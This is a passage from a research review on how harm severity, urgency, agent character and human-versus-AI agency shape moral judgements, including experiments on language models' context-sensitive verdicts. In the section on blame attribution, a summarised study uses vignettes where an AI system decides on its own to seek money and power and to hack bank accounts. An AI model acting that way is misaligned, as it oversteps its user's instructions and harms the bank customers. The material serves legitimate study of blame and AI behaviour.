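The gaps explain part of the reversal. After the division, the agent's effect is about 60 per cent smaller on the plane than in the syphilis story, instead of 75 per cent smaller. The effect of the consequences is about 50 per cent larger, instead of more than twice as large. The gaps would explain the agent's whole decline only if the two motives were a quarter as far apart as loyalty and infidelity. In the philosophers' ratings, they were about two-thirds as far apart.

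This check is rough, mainly because Dubljević and colleagues seem to have standardised the ratings separately for each story, so one standard deviation may not be the same amount of badness in both. If five deaths are many times worse than a curable infection, 1.02 understates the gap on the plane, and the consequences may not have gained any weight.

The gaps are also uncertain, because each comes from only about 50 or 60 ratings. Judging by the reported test statistics, the true gap between illness and health could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 1.25, and the gap between the instructor's motives from about 0.2 to 1.3. If the motives were only 0.2 apart, the agent would have *more* weight on the plane than in the syphilis story. The philosophers may also have seen the gaps differently from the online workers in the main experiments. The check makes it less likely that unequal gaps produced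 the whole reversal, but it can't rule that out.

### The agent's weight can change while the stakes stay low

If the stakes determine how much the agent matters, the agent should matter about equally in two stories with similar stakes. *Morality on the road* tested two everyday driving stories on 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy. In one story, a caring or abusive parent rushes a child to school and either stops at a yellow light or speeds up to beat it. The child either arrives on time or misses school after a minor accident. In the other, a son who is kind or resentful towards a stray dog drives his disabled mother's cat to the vet. He obeys or ignores a stop sign, and either arrives safely or causes an accident.

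In the school story, the agent accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in acceptability, the deed for 12 per cent and the consequences for 4 per cent. The vet story showed no significant effects, and the researchers left it out of their later tests. They suspect it didn't convey the intended differences. That seems plausible, since resentment towards a stray dog is weak evidence of how someone will drive a cat to the vet. But it also means the agent's influence can go from strong to undetectable when the stakes hardly change. In the plane story, the instructor's motive could have had a smaller effect for a similar reason.

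A bad outcome weakened the agent's effect in this study. Participants rated a good driver's conduct 3.0 points higher than a bad driver's when the journey ended well, and 1.7 points higher after a minor accident. The accident therefore reduced the agent's effect by 1.3 points, while five deaths on the plane reduced it by only about 0.1. If severity caused the reduction, the deaths should have reduced the effect more than the accident did.

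The deed doesn't always matter most at low stakes either. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) showed professional ethicists and members of the public everyday traffic scenes as written stories, video clips and immersive simulations. The driver's character had a strong and consistent effect on both groups, whereas breaking a traffic rule or having a collision had less reliable effects. The size of the effects also depended on whether people read about the scene or watched it. Someone comparing a written low-stakes story with a filmed high-stakes one could therefore mistake an effect of the format for one of the stakes.

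A bad deed can also make the agent irrelevant to the judgement. In *Cooperative behavior in the workplace*, neither the agent's intention nor the consequences appeared to matter when the deed was bad. Similarly, when the husband lied and his wife fell ill, his earlier loyalty raised ratings of his conduct by only 0.06 points. But those ratings were already below 2 on a scale that starts at 1, so infidelity could hardly lower them further. In the plane scenario, by contrast, the motive had its largest effect when the deed and the outcome were both bad.

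### Intention and the severity of an injury

The effect of severity is easier to isolate when the story stays the same and only how badly someone gets hurt changes. In an earlier experiment, Li and colleagues compared harm with no harm and found that intention predicted blame far better than the outcome did. In their later experiment, with 930 people, someone always got hurt. In the sushi story, Liu Ming either thinks the tuna is fresh or knows that it isn't, and his colleagues get either diarrhoea or a life-threatening infection. In the other story, Sun Yao sprays insecticide, believing in some versions that a neighbour is out and in others that the neighbour is at home.

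About half the participants judged as outsiders, and the rest imagined being the colleague or the neighbour. The table shows how strongly their ratings of intention and outcome predicted blame.

| Judge | Harm | Intention | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Minor | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Outsider | Severe | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Imagined victim | Minor | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Imagined victim | Severe | 0.35 | 0.57 |

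For outsiders, intention lost more than a third of its predictive strength when the harm was severe. For imagined victims, the decline was smaller and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The coefficient for the outcome hardly changed in either group, though it should have risen if severe harm simply led people to give consequences more weight.

People also gave intention less weight when they imagined being the victim. In an earlier experiment with 592 people, the coefficient for intention was 0.62 for outsiders and 0.40 for imagined victims, about the same difference as severity made among outsiders. However, the questions differed slightly, with outsiders rating how much the agent *should* be blamed and imagined victims saying whether they *would* blame the agent.

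The results for praise are evidence against a general rule about severity. In one story, a warning from Fang Yuan saves a restaurant customer either from an infected wound or from choking to death. Among participants who imagined being helped, the helper's intention predicted praise less well when the help prevented something serious (a coefficient of 0.13) than when it prevented something less serious (0.25). Among outsiders, it predicted praise about equally well in both cases. Higher stakes therefore weakened the role of intention when outsiders assigned blame and when recipients gave praise, but had no clear effect in the other two groups.

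Li and colleagues suggest that a very severe injury may upset people so much that they analyse the agent's intentions less, but they did not measure how upset people were. The scale's upper limit could also produce the drop. A man who knowingly served bad tuna may get nearly the highest rating even if his colleagues only have diarrhoea, so his rating could rise only slightly if the injury were worse.

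Participants may also have thought that the man who believed the tuna was fresh should have checked it, especially once they learned that his colleagues nearly died. They would then blame him more, which would narrow the gap between him and the man who knew. Li and colleagues asked about intention, outcome and severity, but not about carelessness, so their results can't rule this out.

### Character learned from repeated choices

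In some cases, greater harm makes the agent's character count for *more*. Siegel, Crockett and Dolan (2017), in *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences on blame*, showed people choices about whether to give a stranger additional painful electric shocks for more money. Participants believed that earlier volunteers had made these choices, but the researchers had generated them with a computer model. The "bad" agents would give an extra shock for about 40 pence, whereas the "good" ones wanted £2.43. Participants had to work out from the choices which agents were good or bad. They rated each choice from 0 (blameworthy) to 1 (praiseworthy).

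Two studies, each with 40 participants, gave similar results. Some of the good and bad agents faced the same options and made the same choice about two-thirds of the time, so the researchers could compare ratings of identical acts. Bad agents received slightly harsher ratings for these acts, though in the first study this was only a trend.

The agent's character counted for more as the harm grew. When agents chose the more harmful option, each extra shock lowered a bad agent's rating by about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. A good agent's rating fell by about 0.01 less per shock in the first study and 0.02 less in the second. As the harm rises from one extra shock to nine, the gap between good and bad agents would therefore widen by about 0.09 in the first study and 0.18 in the second.

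When the choices were helpful, sparing the victim more shocks also raised praise more for bad agents than for good ones, so a larger benefit would narrow the gap between their ratings. Siegel and colleagues suggest that people watch anyone who might threaten them more closely, and so respond more to everything that person does. If so, character counted for more in harmful choices because people were paying closer attention to the bad agents, not because they thought character matters more when the harm is greater.

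The results may differ from those of the sushi experiment because the agents who gave shocks knew and chose how much harm they would do. An agent who gave nine extra shocks had chosen that number, so greater harm also meant a worse intention. Siegel and colleagues say that their design can't separate the two. Liu Ming may have known that the tuna was dangerous, but he did not choose how ill his colleagues became. A deliberately chosen harm can confirm a low opinion of someone more strongly than a harm that turns out worse by chance. This would explain why severity strengthened the effect of character in the shock experiment and weakened the effect of intention in the sushi experiment, although no one has tested this directly. The shocks were much less serious than a plane crash or a life-threatening infection, so character might still lose influence when lives are at stake.

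### People and machines

A judge may also consider what kind of agent caused the harm. In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave 195 students the trolley dilemma, in which diverting a trolley saves five people but kills one. Either a railway worker or an artificial intelligence program made the decision. On 100-point scales, students blamed the program more than the worker (44 points against 32) and rated its behaviour as less moral (53 against 62). It made no difference whether the agent had diverted the trolley. The kind of agent did not affect ratings of permissibility or wrongness.

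Another 194 students judged the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to save the five is to push someone off a bridge into the trolley's path. This time it didn't matter whether the agent was human, but the students blamed the agent more for pushing (53 points) than for doing nothing (38 points).

The stakes are the same in both dilemmas, since each offers the chance to save five people by killing one. The deed differs, and most people find pushing someone to their death much worse than operating a switch. A shocking deed may therefore draw attention away from the agent, but the comparison doesn't show whether people care less about the agent when more is at stake.

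Even that conclusion is uncertain. When Zhang and colleagues asked 236 students to judge both dilemmas, the effect of the kind of agent did not differ significantly between the dilemmas on any of the four ratings. Blame (p = 0.061) and permissibility (p = 0.088) came closest to significance. In the trolley case, the students rated the program's behaviour as less permissible than the worker's, a difference that did not appear in the first experiment.

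Whether the agent is a human or a robot can still matter when lives are at risk. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (2023) describes a rescue at sea in which two drunk people have caused an accident and endangered an innocent third person. People condemned a rescue robot that saved the two drunk people instead of the innocent victim, but they accepted either choice from a human lifeguard.

In another study, people judged a human and a robot alike unless they were told who had programmed the robot. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, asked 1,002 American adults about a runaway mine train carrying four miners. Diverting the train onto a side track would save them but kill another miner. Each participant judged one of four agents.

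| Agent judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The agent should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot that the company's engineers programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The question about the engineers was whether they may or should program the robot to divert the train. Mentioning the programming lowered permission by 8 to 9 points. The difference from the repairman was statistically significant for the programmed robot (p = 0.027) and borderline for the engineers (p = 0.050). Judgements of what the agent *should* do differed more clearly from those for the unprogrammed robot than from those for the repairman.

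Chen and Xie offer two explanations. The first is that a repairman makes one terrible decision in an emergency, whereas engineers who program a robot have time to think and turn that decision into a standing rule. The second is that people may object to leaving such decisions to a machine. In their written answers, 12.4 per cent of those who judged the programmed robot mainly objected that robots can't be moral agents, compared with 7.6 per cent of those who judged the robot without mention of programmers. If the first explanation is right, mentioning the engineers changes what people think was done as well as who they think is responsible. All four versions threaten the same number of lives, so the study can't show whether mentioning the programmers would matter more or less when less is at stake.

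Control and choice seem to explain much of the difference between humans and machines. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told participants about an AI system that hacks into bank accounts, varied whether the user or the AI chose to do this, and asked participants to rate the blame each deserved from 0 to 100.

| Who decided what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
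|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to make money by hacking banks | 87 | 47 |
| User asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack banks | 50 | 74 |
| AI decides to seek money and power, and to hack banks | 49 | 73 |

People blamed the user more when the user ordered the hacking, even though the AI carried it out, and blamed the AI more when the AI chose the hacking. Whether the AI had also chosen the goal that the hacking served made almost no further difference.

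In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles. When an AI told a person to hack the banks and the person did so, the person got about 87 points of blame and the AI 57. People therefore blamed the human more than the AI whether the human gave the order or followed it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI that follows orders as less free to refuse. When the AI only asked for money and the person chose to hack, the person's blame rose to about 94, whereas an AI that made the same choice had received 74.

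Carro and Lagnado also added the company that developed the AI. The company had either ignored the results of its safety tests or failed to run them. Participants then blamed the user less but blamed the AI about as much as before, perhaps because people divide responsibility among the humans involved and judge the machine separately. The banks' customers lost money in every version, and the researchers did not vary how much.

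### Which features of the agent lose weight

The best evidence that the agent counts for less when harm is severe concerns intention, and it applies to outsiders assigning blame. Even in that evidence, intention predicted blame nearly as well as the outcome did when the harm was severe. The evidence about momentary motives is weaker because it comes from a single story about a hijacking, in which the motive mattered little whether people lived or died. Character that people had observed for themselves influenced their judgements more as agents chose to do more harm, at least when the harm was no more than a few electric shocks.

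We cannot yet tell how much loyalty or other lasting traits matter when lives are at stake, because the instructor differed from the husband in too many ways. We also cannot tell whether higher stakes change the difference between judgements of people and of machines, because none of these experiments compared the two at both low and high stakes.

Alicke's story of the speeding driver would allow a better test. Researchers could write several accident stories, each with the same two motives, and vary the injury from a bruise to a death. If each story also made clear how carefully the driver had been driving, and the rating scale left room for more blame after a death, it would be much harder to explain away a finding that motive matters less as the injury gets worse.

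## What urgency adds to severity

A driver has a better excuse for running a red light when a bleeding passenger's wound is worse. But a worse wound usually also leaves less time, so people may be responding to how bad the harm would be, how soon someone has to act, or both. Severity and urgency don't always go together. A tumour may kill a patient unless a surgeon removes it within three months. Losing a tooth is a much smaller harm, but a dentist can often save a knocked-out tooth only within about an hour. To measure what urgency adds, researchers would have to shorten the deadline without making the threatened harm worse.

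### Four things a deadline can change

A short deadline can remove alternatives. A driver whose passenger needs treatment within five minutes may have to run a red light, even though calling an ambulance would be an option with an hour to spare. A short deadline can also make the harm more certain, because a threat months away may never materialize, or someone else may deal with it.

Urgency can also excuse poor deliberation. An agent with two seconds to decide may miss a better option that almost anyone would have found in ten minutes. This should reduce blame for a bad choice without making the choice more acceptable. A deadline can make inaction look like a choice, because someone who was only waiting while there was plenty of time decides what happens if they still do nothing at the last moment.

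Each possibility needs its own experiment, with the same threatened harm in every version.

| What a short deadline might do | An experiment to isolate it |
|---|---|
| Remove alternatives | Keep the deadline the same, and vary whether the agent could still prevent the harm without breaking a rule |
| Make the harm more certain | Keep the deadline the same, and vary how likely the harm is if nobody acts |
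| Excuse poor deliberation | Give the agent ten seconds or ten minutes to choose between the same options, and ask about both blame and permissibility |
| Make inaction look like a choice | Vary whether the agent will get another chance to act, and ask how wrong it would be to do nothing now |

If a story settled all four points and a shorter deadline still changed people's verdict, they would be responding to urgency itself. The experiments below give only indirect evidence, because they either varied one of these points without a deadline or raised severity and urgency together.

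### A clinic queue and ten blue doors

Wu and colleagues tested the resource-rational theory with their stories about a medical queue and painted doors. In the queue story, a doctor at an urgent care clinic has ten patients in line and would normally treat them in order of arrival. Their symptoms range from mild to moderate in the low-stakes version and from moderate to severe in the high-stakes version. The first patient in line is never the sickest. The waiting times and the gap in severity between the first patient and the sickest one are the same in both versions.

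In the other story, a stranger offers a man named Hank money to paint his ten neighbours' front doors blue. The offer is $50,000 in the low-stakes version and $5 million in the high-stakes version.

For each version, 50 people rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it would be to follow the rule and to break it. Wu and colleagues also asked three language models each question 50 times. The table shows how the average ratings changed from low to high stakes.

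| Judge | Clinic: treat the first in line | Clinic: treat someone else first | Doors: refuse the offer | Doors: accept the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6 → 4.0 | 4.2 → 5.4 | 6.4 → 5.9 | 4.4 → 5.3 |
| GPT-4 | 7.0 → 6.5 | 3.4 → 4.8 | 7.0 → 7.0 | 3.3 → 3.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 → 5.0 | 5.4 → 6.0 | 5.8 → 5.4 | 4.9 → 5.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.0 → 2.1 | 6.5 → 6.3 | 5.0 → 5.0 | 3.5 → 5.1 |

All four changes in people's ratings were statistically significant. In the clinic, higher stakes reversed people's preference, making it more acceptable to treat someone else first than to keep to the queue. Higher stakes also led more people to name a sicker patient when asked whom the doctor should ideally treat first. In the other story, people still found refusing the money more acceptable, even at $5 million. Asked how much Hank should pay each neighbour if he accepted, many people would have split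 the $5 million equally between him and the neighbours as a group. When the offer was $50,000, more people suggested smaller sums that would roughly cover the damage.

We can't tell from the clinic story whether severity or urgency changed people's minds, because patients with worse symptoms are both in more danger and less able to wait. In the painted doors story, nobody is in danger and Hank faces no deadline, yet higher stakes still made breaking the rule more acceptable, so stakes can matter without urgency. The larger change in the clinic story might be due to urgency, or to illness being more serious than money.

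A fairer test would put the patient with the tumour and the patient with the knocked-out tooth in a queue behind someone with a sprained wrist. If people let the dental patient go ahead of the person with the sprain but made the tumour patient wait, urgency would be affecting their verdict more than severity.

The language models, all long since replaced by newer ones, gave mixed results. GPT-4's ratings changed most like people's, but when asked whom the doctor should treat first, it always named the first patient in line. Mixtral's answers approved of breaking the queue whatever the stakes. They were more favourable to Hank accepting the offer when the sum was larger, though they almost always had him give the neighbours nothing. GPT-3.5 often failed the comprehension questions and gave usable ratings only 33 and 21 per cent of the time on the two clinic questions. None of the changes in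 its answers was significant.

Fifty answers from one model also differ from answers by fifty people. GPT-4 often gave nearly the same rating every time, so even its rise from 3.3 to 3.8 was highly statistically significant. That shows the model answered this wording consistently, but Wu and colleagues tried only one wording, and another might have produced a different result.

### How many deaths, and how likely

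Other researchers have varied the threatened harm in *sacrificial dilemmas* like the trolley and footbridge cases. In *Beyond killing one to save five*, Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023) described a plan that would save people from a terrorist attack but require a bystander's death. Participants rated whether the agent should carry out the plan, from −5 (very confident that he should not) to 5 (very confident that he should).

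The average rating was −2.23 for killing 99 people to save 100, 0.11 for killing one to save two, and 2.20 for killing one to save 100. The first two both save one life on balance, so the net number of lives saved can't explain the ratings on its own. In another experiment, killing one to save two, 10 to save 20 and 100 to save 200 received almost the same ratings. With only 135 participants, that experiment could have missed a small difference, but the ratio of lives saved to lives lost clearly mattered more than the number of lives involved.

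Severity therefore seems to matter in proportion to the harm that breaking the rule would cause. In terms of threshold deontology, the condition becomes:

breaking the rule is acceptable if H ÷ c > r

As before, h is the harm averted and c is the harm caused, and r is the lowest ratio of h to c that a person will accept. Someone with an r of 3 would kill one person to save five, but would not kill one to save two or 100 to save 200, however terrible 200 deaths would be. Ryazanov and colleagues think their results fit threshold deontology best. But each participant judged only one version, so the averages can't show whether individuals have a threshold.

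Ryazanov and colleagues also described a missile heading for a house. A man can destroy it with a rocket, but the explosion will kill people standing in a field. Killing one to save two received an average rating of 2.00 in this story, compared with −0.16 in the terrorist story. Changing the story therefore affected ratings about as much as saving 100 people instead of two. One possible reason is that the plan in the terrorist story requires the bystander's death, whereas the deaths in the field are a side effect.

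Another experiment, with 603 participants, varied how likely the missile was to hit the house. As the chance fell, the number of people in the house rose, so expected deaths stayed the same. For example, Bob could kill one person to prevent the certain deaths of two people in one version, and to remove a 1 per cent chance that 200 would die in another. The table gives the results averaged over three ratios of lives saved to lives lost.

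| Chance that the missile hits the house | Average rating | Share in favour of firing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.41 | 40% |
| 10% | 0.74 | 60% |
| 20% | 1.02 | 66% |
| 50% | 1.23 | 68% |
| 100% | 2.62 | 84% |

People were much more willing to kill to prevent a certain harm than an unlikely one. In a separate experiment with 616 people, it made no clear difference whether the deaths in the field were certain or only possible, as long as the expected number stayed the same.

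A deadline could make breaking a rule more acceptable by making the threatened harm seem certain. The effect might be small unless the harm went from possible to nearly inevitable, since ratings rose by only about half a point when the chance of harm went from 10 to 50 per cent.

Stating that the harm is certain isn't enough to rule out this explanation. In *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination*, Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues found across seven studies with 968 participants that people's intuitions about probability overrode the outcomes they had been given. Participants might believe that a flood due in an hour is certain but doubt that a flood due next month is. Researchers studying deadlines would need to ask participants how likely they think the harm is.

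### When someone gets hurt whatever happens

A driver whose brakes fail may have time only to choose what to hit. In *Moral choice when harming is unavoidable*, Berman and Kupor (2020) tested how people choose when every option does some harm, though they set no deadline. They asked 371 people to imagine being a doctor who could remove life support from dying children and give the money saved to cancer research.

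Some participants could remove it from one child, saving $60,000, or leave the child alone, and 28.6 per cent chose to remove it. Others had to remove it from either one child, saving $800, or two children, saving $50,000, and 69.9 per cent chose two. Far more people accepted an extra death in the second version, even though it saved $49,200 instead of $60,000.

Berman and Kupor suggest that once people can't avoid breaking a moral rule, they want the harm to be worth it. In another of their experiments, participants chose between fertilisers that would feed hungry children. When both fertilisers damaged the ozone layer, 61.5 per cent chose to do more damage to feed more children, compared with 21.6 per cent when one fertiliser was harmless. Those who couldn't avoid doing damage also said they had thought more about getting enough benefit from the damage than about limiting it.

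This could explain some judgements about emergencies, but it applies better to the driver whose brakes fail than to the one at the red light, who can still wait. In most sacrificial dilemmas, the agent can also choose not to act, and so harm nobody directly.

People are more willing to say they would kill someone when doing nothing wouldn't save that person. In *Moral judgment reloaded*, Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014) gave 43 Spanish students 46 dilemmas. In 22 of them, the victim would die anyway, as when a failing helicopter will crash with everyone on board unless someone throws a patient out. Students rated whether they would kill the victim on a scale from 1 (no) to 7 (yes). The average was 4.63 when the victim would die anyway and 4.15 when the victim would otherwise live.

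The difference between using a death to save others and causing it as a side effect almost disappeared when the victim was doomed. The averages were 4.58 and 4.69 in those cases, compared with 3.89 and 4.41 when the victim could have lived. However, the two groups of dilemmas used different scenarios, so other details may have contributed. The students also reported what they would do, which may differ from what they thought acceptable.

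The lifeboat dilemma in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) offers a closer comparison, although the study wasn't designed to test this. An overloaded lifeboat will sink unless someone throws an injured passenger overboard. One group of Swedish students read that the passenger would not survive in any case, and about 71 per cent thought it right to throw the passenger out. A new group then read the dilemma without that detail, and only about 21 per cent agreed. The new group also had to remember some digits, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 50 percentage points.

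These results suggest that people find it easier to accept killing when waiting would protect nobody. A deadline could have the same effect when it makes it clear that the victim will die with everyone else. But accepting killing in these cases is different from treating inaction as equivalent to action. In *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, participants accepted a sacrifice 64 per cent of the time when they had to carry it out, and 73 per cent when they only had to let someone else do so. A researcher could test whether this gap narrows when the participant has one last chance to intervene.

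### Hurrying the judge

The psychologist Joshua Greene has argued that people have a fast emotional reaction against harming someone with their own hands, and need slower reasoning to overrule it and save the greater number. If this version of *dual-process* theory is right, people who have to judge quickly should more often reject harming someone to save more people.

Suter and Hertwig (2011), in *Time and moral judgment*, tested how time pressure affects moral judgement with 67 students, who had time to read each dilemma before they saw the question. Some then had to answer within eight seconds, while others had to wait three minutes. In dilemmas where someone uses force to kill one person as a means of saving others, students rejected the killing in 52 per cent of the hurried answers and 31 per cent of the slow ones. In a second experiment, 80 students were only told to answer quickly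 or to think carefully, and the figures were similar, at 50 and 32 per cent. Time made no clear difference in the other dilemmas.

Tinghög and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Half had to answer within 35 seconds and half had to wait at least that long. Across four dilemmas, hurried people approved of the sacrifice 48.6 per cent of the time and the others 45.3 per cent, but the difference was not significant. Greene's theory most clearly predicts that hurry will reduce approval in the footbridge dilemma, but there it raised approval from 15 to 25 per cent. In the lifeboat dilemma, it lowered approval from 51 to 46 per cent.

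The different time limits may explain some of the disagreement. Suter and Hertwig limited only the time for answering, whereas the 35-second limit apparently included reading the dilemma. But Suter and Hertwig's result also came from small groups and only three dilemmas of the relevant kind. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 results from 14,003 participants. The average effect was in the direction that Greene's theory predicts but was not significant. Rehren also found no significant effect in the dilemmas that should suit the theory best. Time limits were only one of several ways of encouraging or hindering careful thought that the analysis covered.

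The effect of time pressure may also depend on how much harm is averted. Trémolière and Bonnefon (2014), in *Efficient kill-save ratios ease up the cognitive demands on counterintuitive moral utilitarianism*, found that distraction and time pressure no longer made people less willing to kill one person when doing so would save 500. Perhaps the right answer seems obvious when so many lives are at stake. Ryazanov and colleagues object that in some of these dilemmas the victim would have died anyway, which could have made the killing easier to accept.

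*Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* studied a game in which two players choose whether to cooperate with or exploit each other, and can then punish each other. Players under time pressure were less likely to punish a partner who had exploited their cooperation, but more likely to punish one who had cooperated. They also punished more indiscriminately. So time pressure doesn't consistently make people harsher or more lenient, but it may make them worse at matching the punishment to what the other person did.

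### What a quick decision says about character

How quickly an agent decides can also affect what people think of the agent. In *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character* (2013), Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro found that people thought worse of someone who quickly decided to do wrong than of someone who did the same thing after hesitating, and better of someone who quickly decided to do right. People took speed as a sign that the agent was certain and had no conflicting motives.

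In a real emergency, a quick decision should be weaker evidence that someone had no doubts, since everyone has to decide quickly. Someone who breaks a rule after two seconds probably had no doubts if they had an hour to decide, but may have had serious ones if they had only those two seconds.

But an emergency might also reveal character because it leaves no time to calculate. Suter and Hertwig recall Wesley Autrey, a construction worker who saw a man fall onto the New York subway tracks in 2007 as a train approached. Autrey jumped down and held the man in the trench between the rails, and both survived. He could hardly have considered how this would look or what he might gain, so people may admire him more than if he had had ten minutes to think.

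Researchers could find out which effect is stronger by varying both how long the agent had and how long the agent took. If observers allow for the deadline, a quick decision should affect their view of the agent's character only when the agent could have taken longer. If they think emergencies show what people are really like, a quick decision should affect their view more when the agent had no time to spare.

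## How severity and context change language models' verdicts

Researchers can give a language model the same dilemmas that psychologists give to people, then make the harm worse or change who suffers it. But a model's verdict can change even when only the order or labels of the options do. A study of severity therefore has to show that the harm, rather than the presentation of the question, changed the verdict.

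### Measuring a model's preference

A language model writes text one piece at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next piece. The software then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Researchers therefore usually measure a moral preference as a probability, such as how likely the model is to choose the option that breaks a rule.

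Researchers can estimate how likely a model is to answer "A" or "B" by asking the question many times and counting the answers. They can also read the model's probabilities for "A" and "B" directly, which takes fewer queries, but some companies don't disclose them. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested five models between January and April 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, but had to leave out Claude because Anthropic doesn't disclose these probabilities. It also had to turn off "reasoning", the working that many newer models write before they answer, because the method can't extract the probabilities afterwards.

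Researchers also need to swap the order of the options. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined an earlier experiment in which models decided whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. When the two groups differed in size, the first option, "Case 1", spared the larger group about 75 per cent of the time. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore have seemed to favour saving more lives. It would also have seemed to prefer pets to humans, because Case 1 usually spared the pets. If each option comes first half the time, a model that always picks the first one shows no preference for either group.

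### Making a harm more noticeable

Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, used these precautions to test how context changes a model's verdict. They started with MoralChoice, a collection of dilemmas in which one option breaks a common moral rule, such as "do not kill", and the other keeps it. In one dilemma, a gang is holding hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. They used GPT-4o to write up to three versions of each dilemma, then checked the new versions by hand.

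| Version | What changes in the hostage story | Number of dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | Killing the leader could also stop more deaths and crimes | 269 |
| Emotion | The hostages scream and beg for help on a recording | 138 |
| Relationship | The hostages are your family | 178 |

The resulting collection, Contextual MoralChoice, has 302 basic dilemmas. For each version of a dilemma, the researchers asked the model to pick a letter, to compare the two actions, or to repeat the action it preferred. They put each of these three questions in both orders, ten times each, which gave 3 × 2 × 10 = 60 answers. The share of answers that break the rule, averaged over the three forms of the question, is the model's preference. The effect of the context is then:

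shift = P(breaks the rule in the new version) − P(breaks the rule in the basic version)

Suppose a model chooses to kill the gang's leader in 12 of 60 answers to the basic story and in 18 of 60 when the hostages are family. This is a shift of 10 percentage points, from 20% to 30%. An average shift of 10 points over many dilemmas could mean that the model became slightly more willing to break the rule in all of them, or that it reversed its answer completely in one out of ten. Sauter and Schirmer therefore also counted reversals. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 gave decisive answers to the basic dilemmas but often reversed them when the new version stressed emotions or consequences.

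They tested 22 models in November 2025, ranging from small open models to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the basic dilemmas, 19 of the 22 mostly kept to the rule. Nearly all moved towards breaking it when the context changed, most by 5 to 15 points. On average across all the models, stated consequences had the largest effect, followed by emotion and then relationships. Some models were exceptions, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which responded more to emotion and relationships.

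GPT-5.1's verdicts shifted by only 5.3 points for consequences, 3.7 for emotion and 4.7 for relationships. Turning on its reasoning changed these figures by less than 1.5 points. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, reasoning reduced the effect of consequences from 17.5 points to 11.6.

Models that usually kept to the rule moved about as much as those that broke it more often. For stated consequences, the line that best fits the 22 models is:

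P(new version) = 0.07 + 1.07 × P(basic version)

A model that breaks the rule 30 per cent of the time in the basic dilemmas would do so about 39 per cent of the time after the change, and one that starts at 45 per cent would reach about 55 per cent. The estimate is 1.07, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.86 to 1.28, so stricter models may change somewhat more or less than others.

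Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people, who judged 20 of the dilemmas and saw one version of each.

| Version | Average shift among people, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship | 12.2 | 5 to 19 |
| Emotion | 10.5 | 4 to 18 |
| Consequences | 8.3 | 4 to 13 |

The order among people is the reverse of the models' average order, but the intervals overlap so much that the true order among people could be different. Participants were also told to follow their gut feeling, which may have favoured emotion and family ties over weighing consequences. Most participants were young Europeans, and the models' averages come from many more dilemmas than the 20 in the survey.

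### Agreeing on the basic case but not on the change

A model can give the same answers as people to the basic dilemmas and still respond differently when the details change. Sauter and Schirmer first checked how often each model matched people's overall preference in the 20 basic dilemmas. They then tested whether the changes that most affected people's answers also most affected the model's. The next table gives the correlations for this second test.

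| Model | Agreement on basic dilemmas | Correlation: consequences | Correlation: emotion | Correlation: relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 65% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 | 35% | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.18 |

OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed with people on only about a third of the basic dilemmas, but its verdicts shifted with consequences and emotion in ways that resembled people's shifts more than any other model's in the table did. So a developer who checks only whether a model gives the usual human answer to standard cases won't learn how it responds to new details. The table is still a poor guide to which model is most like people, because with 20 dilemmas a correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be statistically significant, and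 most in the table don't.

In one dilemma, a soldier had orders to stand down while civilians were in danger. All three changes shifted people's judgements a lot but hardly affected the models' answers. In another, about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, spelling out the harm that a ban would prevent shifted people's judgements moderately but made some models reverse their answers completely.

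### Why this is not a test of severity

Sauter and Schirmer tried to make each harm more noticeable without making it worse. The hostages are in the same danger whether or not anyone hears them scream, so a model that changes its answer is responding to the description rather than to a greater harm. The version that states consequences comes closest to testing severity, because some readers might count the gang's further crimes as an extra harm to prevent. But it also gives the model an argument for breaking the rule.

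The study also has no version with morally irrelevant extra text, as Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge. The consequences versions are about 10 words longer than the basic ones, and the added words might have some effect regardless of their content. But length can't explain all the shifts, since the relationship versions add only one or two words on average and still shifted most models' verdicts.

### Changing the response from inside the model

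Sauter and Schirmer also tried to control how strongly a model responds to context, using a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. While a model processes text, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called *activations*. The researchers recorded these for the basic and changed versions of 106 dilemmas, subtracted one from the other, and averaged the differences. They gave more weight to dilemmas in which the change had made the model more willing to break the rule. In *activation steering*, researchers add a multiple of such a difference while the model processes a new dilemma:

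new activations = old activations + α × average difference

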